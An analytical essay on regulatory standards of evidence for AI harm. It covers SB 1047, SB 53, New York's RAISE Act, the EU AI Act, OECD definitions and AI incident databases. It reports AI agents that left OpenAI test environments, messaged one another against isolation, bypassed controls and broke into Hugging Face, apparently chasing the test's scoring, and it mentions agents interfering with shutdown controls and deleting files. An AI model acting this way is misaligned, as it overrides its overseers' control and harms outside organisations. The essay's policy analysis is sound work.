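# What counts as evidence of harm when regulating advanced AI systems

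## Why evidence of harm is disputed in AI regulation

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence have to decide what counts as evidence that a system is harmful. Some harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, have already happened. For harms that may never happen, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped to design, regulators have only test results, experiments and forecasts. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how far to rely on such evidence, and about whether legislators should wait for stronger evidence before passing a law.

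### The dispute over SB 1047

California had this argument in 2024 over a bill called SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which in practice meant frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The bill would have required developers to test each model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps against any danger they found. They would also have needed outside safety audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency.

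Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models involving mass casualties or weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored. She added that nobody yet had the standardized tests a developer would need to establish whether a model could cause a critical harm.

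Those two complaints are slightly at odds, because if good tests do not exist, a shortage of alarming results is weak evidence that the models are safe. But Lofgren thought supporters of a restrictive law had to make their case first, so she did not need to show that the models were safe. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made this argument to the speaker of the state assembly on 19 August, saying that the bill had a "lack of evidentiary basis" and addressed speculative misuse when scams and nonconsensual pornography were already evident. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Eshoo, had by then written to the governor, Gavin Newsom. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of advocacy groups, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead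 of their misuse.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the risks were well documented. He cited a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens, and an expert who had tested one model intensively and found great improvement within a year. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models. On the missing standards, he thought that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never legislate. None of his examples was a mass-casualty event, and Lofgren had not denied that experts were worried. Both could be right about the facts because they were counting different things as evidence.

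Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, for reasons that match neither letter. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he seems to have meant data on where their abilities were heading. A state can have such data before anybody gets hurt, but he did not say what the data would have to show. He also objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be as dangerous. Wiener replied in a press release from the California State Senate that leading AI experts had helped to craft the bill, and he rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis.

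After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, the report, published in June 2025, cited an evaluation in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virologists, and a statement by Anthropic that its newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create bioweapons. Both were evidence of what models could do rather than of injuries they had caused. Later that year Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

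Then came events. In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, got out of the environments in which OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them and broke into the systems of other organizations, among them Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 18 September Newsom cited such break-ins, along with apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, as reasons for the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked state agencies for recommendations on four measures:

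- independent verifiers working inside the developers' laboratories
- independent verification of the safety documents that developers must file
- a kill switch for frontier models
- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report, to take in loss of control over an AI system

The bill he vetoed included both outside audits and the kill switch. The order places no requirements on developers, though a panel of experts [recommended](#) binding versions that November.

 

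The recommendations listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) include mandatory independent testing and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

Newsom may have acted because of politics as well as evidence, so his order does not by itself show that the evidence had met his standard. The break-ins were real, but far smaller than the catastrophes Wiener had in mind in 2024. The political situation had also changed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes growing public alarm, industry leaders who had endorsed a slowdown, and a governor likely to run for president in 2028. Newsom's own explanation, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), was that "the stakes are too high to wait or delay action".

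### Harm, hazard, risk and proof

The dispute arises partly because people use the words "harm" and "hazard" loosely. A *harm* is a setback that has already occurred to a protected interest, such as life, health, property, privacy or equal treatment. For example, a patient follows a chatbot's advice on a dose of medicine, takes too much and ends up in hospital. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not done so. If the chatbot recommends the same wrong dose but a pharmacist catches the mistake, the patient is unharmed, but the faulty chatbot remains a hazard. In these terms, Wiener answered Lofgren's request for evidence of harm with evidence of hazards.

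*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose that an ordinary dosing error has a one in ten chance each year of killing one patient, and that a faulty update, which would give every user a wrong dose at once, has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Each risk is 0.1 expected deaths a year. But a regulator who watches the hospital records for ten years has about a 65% chance of seeing the first kind of death and a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the second. A clean record is therefore poor evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch in which it was destroyed.

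The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act on a claim. One agency might restrict the chatbot as soon as it gives wrong doses in a laboratory test, while another might wait until doctors have traced actual poisonings to it. The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce the evidence or lose. When there is little evidence either way, this alone can decide the outcome, because the chatbot stays on the market if the agency bears the burden and off the market if the developer does.

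A regulator can then make two kinds of mistake. Banning the chatbot when it would have hurt nobody is a *false positive*, and leaving it alone when it poisons people is a *false negative*. A stricter standard of proof makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Better evidence, such as a careful trial with patients, can reduce both. False negatives are easier to notice, because poisoned patients turn up in hospital, whereas nobody can identify the particular people a banned chatbot would have helped.

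### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to make decisions about AI with limited scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

A regulation can be unnecessary because the product is harmless, or ineffective because it fails to reduce a real danger, as when patients ignore a warning label. Several objections to SB 1047 were of the second kind. Newsom feared that a law aimed at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, and Lofgren and Eshoo argued that people could release a model openly in another state and Californians would still download it. Someone could accept all of Wiener's evidence of danger and still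 oppose his bill on these grounds.

Waiting for more evidence is difficult because AI systems change while researchers study them. By the time a trial of the dosing chatbot is finished, the developer may have replaced the underlying model. Regulators also cannot rely on evidence accumulating with time, because developers hold much of it. Casper and colleagues argue that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence makes that evidence harder to get.

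The dilemma is worse for some harms than for others. The 2025 International AI Safety Report listed scams, nonconsensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations as harms that were already occurring. It found only partial evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI, and experts' predictions about these differed widely. The break-ins of 2026 have since strengthened the evidence on hacking considerably, but have strengthened the evidence on biological attacks much less.

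People dispute even the harms on the first list. Lofgren treated discrimination by AI systems as an established problem. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, who called action against it "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination. People can disagree about how many cases make a problem, and about whether the AI system or something else caused the unequal result.

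### What different fields accept as evidence

No single scientific standard would settle these disagreements. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who led a 2025 call for evidence-based AI policy, makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025). He says that evidence in health policy might mean the results of randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not and compare how they fare. In economic policy, it might mean a forecast. Health researchers also use observational data, which come from patients whose treatment wasn't assigned by an experimenter, and economists also use theory and measurements of the past.

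Standards of evidence differ between fields for practical reasons. A drug company can give the same pill to thousands of people and count what happens, but a central bank cannot run the economy twice. It also cannot wait until inflation has arrived, because by then it is too late to prevent it, so it acts on models it knows are imperfect.

AI regulation needs both trial data and less direct evidence. A trial could show whether patients who consult a chatbot about doses make more mistakes than patients who do not. A trial that let an AI-designed pathogen cause harm would be unethical, so evidence about that risk has to come from partial experiments, tests of what the model can do, and forecasts. These sources may be familiar to people who work on economic policy but seem like poor substitutes for data to people trained in medicine.

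Economists can check their predictions against decades of recessions and recoveries. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence have no past data to calibrate them. This objection is strongest against precise probabilities for unprecedented events, and weaker against a claim that a particular model can already carry out a particular dangerous task, because a tester can check that claim.

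### From a definition of harm to a decision

A regulator acting on evidence has to begin with the law's definition of harm, because it determines which evidence is relevant. For example, reports of wrong doses that pharmacists caught in time would matter under a statute that covers hazards but count for little under one that requires an injury.

Evidence about the dosing chatbot might include a count of incidents, proof that the chatbot caused a particular patient's illness, results from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a trial with patients, and a forecast of what a more capable version could do. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions. To turn a count of poisonings into a rate, regulators also need to know how many patients followed the advice. A high error score on the benchmark does not show that patients act on the errors.

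It also matters who checks the evidence. The developer knows most about the chatbot and also has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside evaluator has less at stake but may depend on the developer for access, and often for payment.

Even with sound evidence of harm, the agency must still decide whether to ban the chatbot, adopt a narrower rule, require more testing, or leave it alone. A ban would block the chatbot's good advice to patients as well as its bad advice, could restrict what people may lawfully publish or read, and might discourage other companies from building something better. The agency has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm it expects to prevent, using uncertain estimates of both.

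## How laws define the harm that must be shown

An AI safety statute covers only the harms it lists. It sets a minimum size for some of them and often specifies how an AI system must have caused them.

If a chatbot that runs on a frontier model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and the error kills a patient, the death is a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act, and the provider may have to report it within days. Under California's law on frontier models, the developer would probably not have to report the death, or even a hundred deaths from the same advice, because giving bad medical advice is not one of the acts that the law covers.

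### California's definition and its copies

The California law is SB 53, the milder bill that Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of this has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

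- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. For example, a model does not pose a catastrophic risk under the law by repeating what a published textbook says about toxins.

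This definition determines which risks developers must look for in advance. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These documents can cover risks that have not yet injured anybody, so test results and forecasts count as evidence.

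A separate and narrower definition, of a *critical safety incident*, determines which events developers must report. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
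- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause applies before anybody suffers harm, and it has the most conditions. It does not cover a model that gets past its developer's monitoring because of an ordinary software fault, since that model has not used deceptive techniques. Thieves who copy a frontier model's weights have not caused a critical safety incident if nobody has been injured, even though the developer cannot get the weights back and injuries may come years later.

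A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that learned that its model was likely to cause a first death within days would have no duty under this clause to warn anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer or had already caused one of the listed harms.

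New York and Illinois adopted both definitions almost word for word, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, but they changed the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also gives developers 72 hours from the point of reasonable belief. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both states keep California's 24-hour rule. A New York developer therefore has to act on weaker proof than a California developer, whose 15 days start at discovery, but the kinds of harm are the same. Under New York's law, a fall in the value of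 shares does not count as property damage.

New York first chose a lower threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report any "safety incident", which included events suggesting that a model *could* cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The replacement adopted California's definition, which in most cases requires that somebody be hurt first.

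### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
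- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to count as a serious incident. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects women can also cause one, even if nobody is physically injured. But the harm must have occurred, so a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time does not count.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This legal category includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The duty applies once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, even if the provider has no proof.

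Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with *systemic risk*, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of such models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is capable enough to qualify, and its definition of systemic risk contains no casualty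 figure. As in California, foreseeable harm is enough to require a developer to assess its model, but the developer generally has to report an event only once it has caused actual harm.

In *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission said that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. Its practical effect became doubtful that summer, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say that the technical standards and national authorities for the high-risk rules were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027.

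According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the Omnibus does not seem to have moved its start date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and until they apply, it is hard to see which providers Article 73 could bind. In practice, the duty will probably begin in December 2027. Article 55 is not postponed, and its duties have applied since August 2025.

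The Omnibus also prohibits companies from marketing AI systems intended to generate nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and this rule does not require a victim. The ban extends to systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome." A regulator could establish most of this by testing the system. Legislators may have been willing to act on a hazard because such images were already circulating widely, so the harm they do to people was already known.

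### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has separate terms for events that cause harm and events that could. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), it defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use one or more AI systems, or from a malfunction in them. The harms it lists are:

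- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches.

The EU's list of outcomes closely resembles the OECD's, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission wants its monitoring to align with the OECD's. But the AI Act makes only the more serious incidents reportable, and it has no corresponding duty for hazards, which are events that might have caused harm. This difference is understandable because the OECD can include hazards easily when its definitions aren't binding. If a legislature included them, it would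 create a legal duty, with penalties for companies that misjudged what was plausible.

### What the definitions leave out

Near misses are the clearest omission from these laws. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and an engineer disconnected it just before it reached the ventilators, where it could have killed patients, none of the three state laws would require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The EU's act would require one only if the break-in itself had done serious harm.

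Developers in the United States have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet led to concrete harm, the broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026. Laws with other purposes sometimes apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. But a developer may not have to report alarming behavior it sees in a test if no data leaked and the behavior did not affect investors or consumers.

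Gradual harm is a problem for the state laws because they count casualties and damage per incident. If an AI agent, acting without human direction, stole $100 from each of 20 million bank accounts over a year, the total would be $2 billion. The laws cover theft without oversight, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 20 million. If each theft were a separate incident, none would come near the threshold.

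The EU also has difficulty with harm from several systems at once. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system and a single failure. One of its examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose although no sellers had agreed to raise them. Each algorithm may have worked as designed, so there is no malfunctioning system to report. Another is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers split their operation into harmless-looking tasks and had Anthropic's model, Claude, carry them out without showing it the whole plan.

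Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative harm from interacting systems, which the OECD's wording ("one or more AI systems", "series of events") already does. I think noticing such an incident is the harder problem. A company that sells pricing software sees its own customers' prices and may not know that its software is reacting to a competitor's software. Their other request, for channels through which researchers, users and whistleblowers can report, is therefore at least as important. California, New York and Illinois all let members of the public submit reports, though only of critical safety incidents.

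The state definitions also omit injuries that are neither physical nor financial. A lender's model that rejects applicants because of their race violates their rights without physically injuring them. In the EU, this can be a serious incident. A&O Shearman notes that financial firms, which already report technical failures under another regulation, must file an additional report under the AI Act only for violations of fundamental rights. Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 largely ignored discrimination also applies to SB 53.

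The EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" can include mental illness, but California's "bodily injury" does not naturally include it. Even a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not be reportable in California as a critical safety incident, because the developer had not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. Consumer-protection or negligence law might still apply.

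### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI test and reached the internet without anyone directing them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had been exchanging messages. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. No public account describes a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

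Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a federal bill, H.R. 9917, and cited the breach as an example of the risks it addresses. The posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, before either disclosure.

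That draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and to report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The term includes:

- interference by anyone or anything with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
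- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The casualty and damage thresholds are much lower than California's, and three of the four categories require no injury. But all four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began in a test.

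| Definition | Is the breach reportable? | Closest clause | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, with the same wording in New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | Deception to subvert the developer's controls | Whether the agents used deceptive techniques, and whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York's original RAISE Act, since replaced | Probably | Autonomous behavior that no user requested | Whether the event suggested that the models could cause critical harm |
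| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | A high-risk system: the agents were general-purpose models under test |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly | Serious harm to property, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | How much damage the agents did, whether they exposed personal data, and whether the models were on the EU market |
| H.R. 9917, draft of 13 July | Unclear | Loss-of-control scenario | Whether an event that starts in a test and ends outside it counts as structured testing |
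| OECD (no duty to report) | At least a hazard, and an incident if it harmed property | Harm to property | How much harm the agents did |

The California result depends on the word "deceptive". According to CNA, OpenAI said the agents bypassed its internal controls, which is part of what the deception clause requires. But an agent can bypass a control without deceiving anyone, by finding a way out that nobody had closed. The unsanctioned messages suggest that OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed, but they do not by themselves show that the agents hid anything from the company.

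The clause's exception for tests is less of an obstacle, because it covers only tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking. A regulator could also make a fair case that the breach demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, since an autonomous cyberattack is one of the acts in California's definition of that risk.

If OpenAI had concluded on 21 July that the clause applied, it would have had to report by 5 August under California's law. The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois would have required a report by 24 July if they had been in force. OpenAI may have filed a report, but outsiders would not necessarily know, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

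Among existing laws, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act may come closest to requiring OpenAI to report what happened. The act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it can apply to OpenAI even though the company is in California. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report, with a five-day limit. But Article 2(8) of the act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that it had set up a closed test, and a regulator could respond that the conditions became real when the agents reached another company's systems.

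The same ambiguity is sharper in H.R. 9917. The draft defines red-teaming, an adversarial search for a system's flaws, as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. On that reading, the exclusion for red-teaming stopped applying when they got out, and looking for the scoring method instead of doing the assigned task would count as pursuing an unintended goal. But the draft also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, so a company could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. A short amendment could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside the test.

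### How high the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that a low one would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer runs a million test sessions a year and an agent breaks some rule in one of every thousand. If each violation were reportable, that company alone would send the state 1,000 reports a year, most of them trivial. Officials would have to pick out the few that mattered, and the developer's safety staff would spend their time on paperwork.

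A low threshold could also discourage testing. Developers find dangerous behavior mostly by testing for it, so a duty to report every finding puts the greatest burden on the developers who test the most. I find this the most convincing reason to exempt behavior that a test was designed to provoke, as California does. It is a weaker reason to exempt everything that happens during a test, because that would include events no tester intends, such as an attack on a third party's systems.

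Narrow definitions are also easier to enact. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and Newsom signed it after rejecting the broader bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the law as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting AI development.

This evidence base will stay small, though, if most reportable events require a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage. Catastrophes are rare, and the first report of one would arrive after it had happened. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature describes incident reports as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", which calls for reports of hazards. A separate federal proposal would require companies to report attempts by AI systems to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called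 it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA.

How low the threshold should be depends partly on what happens after a report. In California, the Office of Emergency Services reviews it in confidence and publishes anonymized totals once a year. A mistaken report takes up some of the developer's staff time, so there is little reason to require proof of injury first. Under H.R. 9917, a covered incident would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a company to shut its system down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A false positive could then cut off every customer who relied on the system. Because the bill uses one definition for both reporting and shutdown orders, any change that made more warnings reportable would also let the government order shutdowns in more cases.

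Legislators could avoid this by requiring reports of hazards but reserving emergency orders for incidents or imminent danger. They could also limit the number of reports without making injury a condition, for example by requiring one whenever an AI system gains unauthorized access to a computer outside the developer's control. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and few, if any, of the thousand trivial violations in the example. It would miss a model that deceived its developer without gaining such access, so the law would still need the deception clause.

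From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident", so proposals to widen that definition have to come from elsewhere, as the expert panel's did in November 2026.

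## Counting incidents and turning counts into rates

Public counts of AI incidents come mostly from the news. Few events meet the thresholds in the new reporting laws, so researchers have built databases from press reports, submissions from the public and companies' own disclosures. One well-known database holds roughly 1,700 incidents and another about 19,500, although both try to cover the whole world. The gap is probably due more to how the two projects find and count events than to what happened.

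### From an event to a database entry

Suppose a patient takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. The doctor who treats the overdose may never ask why the patient took that dose, and then nobody will connect it with AI. If the patient mentions the chatbot, the hospital may record it only in a confidential file. The case usually reaches a public database only if somebody tells a journalist, files a lawsuit or posts about it online.

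The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and human editors decide what to do with them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it?
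- Did somebody suffer harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editors would include the poisoning. They would also include a well-documented near miss in which a pharmacist caught the dose, because the pharmacist is independent of the chatbot. If the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the dose, they would usually leave the case out. They also leave out most errors that occur only in testing, and wrong answers that nobody relies on.

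Next, the editors check for duplicates. Several articles about the same poisoning go into one record, and if the family sues a year later, the lawsuit goes there too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of more than 3,000 reports and about 750 incidents, or about four reports per incident. By 21 September 2026, the newest record on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1,697. The actual number of incidents in the database is probably a little lower, since editors retire a number when they merge two records. They do not investigate whether an allegation is true, which is why many of the titles contain the word "reportedly".

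The OECD's monitor is automated and uses only news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models read the summaries of about 1,000 AI-related events a day and sort the events into incidents, hazards and everything else. They then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three of the articles to write the event's title and assign a severity. To find duplicates, the software selects the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether any belongs with the new event.

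The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If the patient's family sued six months later, the monitor might show two incidents where the AI Incident Database would show one.

By 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, or roughly 33 more a day. Few people would count every entry as an incident. Of the first 17 entries dated 1 December, six were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit. Two of the other 11 seem to describe the same breach of Canadian government networks, and one of those two also covers a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network and harmed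 nobody.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. *How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that a language model sorts 1,600 of the database's records by cause, type of harm and severity. A rise that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore only one piece of evidence.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the model rates the severity of ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). People find these ratings difficult too. In a pilot study reported in the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual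 consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. The best model reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classifications only after the researchers had refined its instructions on the same 10 incidents. Claims that *severe* incidents are increasing are therefore less reliable than claims that incidents overall are increasing.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database covers only AI agents. ITWeb reported in October 2026 that it listed 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorized file deletions, cyber intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. ITWeb does not explain where the reports come from or how the database's staff decide which to include, so the total is hard to interpret. The same article mentions that OpenAI had disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. If the staff gave each of those cases its own entry, the total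 would more than double.

### Why a count can rise

A simple equation describes how events get lost on the way to a database:

**recorded incidents = true incidents × probability of detection × probability of reporting**

An incident is detected when somebody notices the harm and connects it with an AI system. The probability of reporting applies only to detected incidents.

Suppose that chatbots poison 1,000 patients in a year, doctors trace 20% of the cases to a chatbot, and 5% of those reach a newspaper. The databases record 10 cases. The next year only 500 patients are poisoned. But doctors have learned to ask about chatbots and trace 40% of the cases, and journalists have become interested and cover 10% of those. The databases now record 20 cases, so the count has doubled while the harm has halved. (The equation ignores errors by the databases themselves. Duplicates and false allegations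 raise the count, and a shortage of editors lowers it.)

Real incident counts also change when editors change where they look. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reported 108 new records in the AI Incident Database for November 2025 to January 2026. The next roundup had 109, and the one for May to July had 148, a rise of 36%. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo, where fake videos around an election had prompted Atherton to search the local press and then work backward through older stories. The batch also includes an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

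Without searches like these, the record overrepresents wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events. One of the 148 records is about a robotaxi that floodwater swept into a waterway. Software that rejects people's applications for benefits is less newsworthy, and the people it rejects may not know that it exists.

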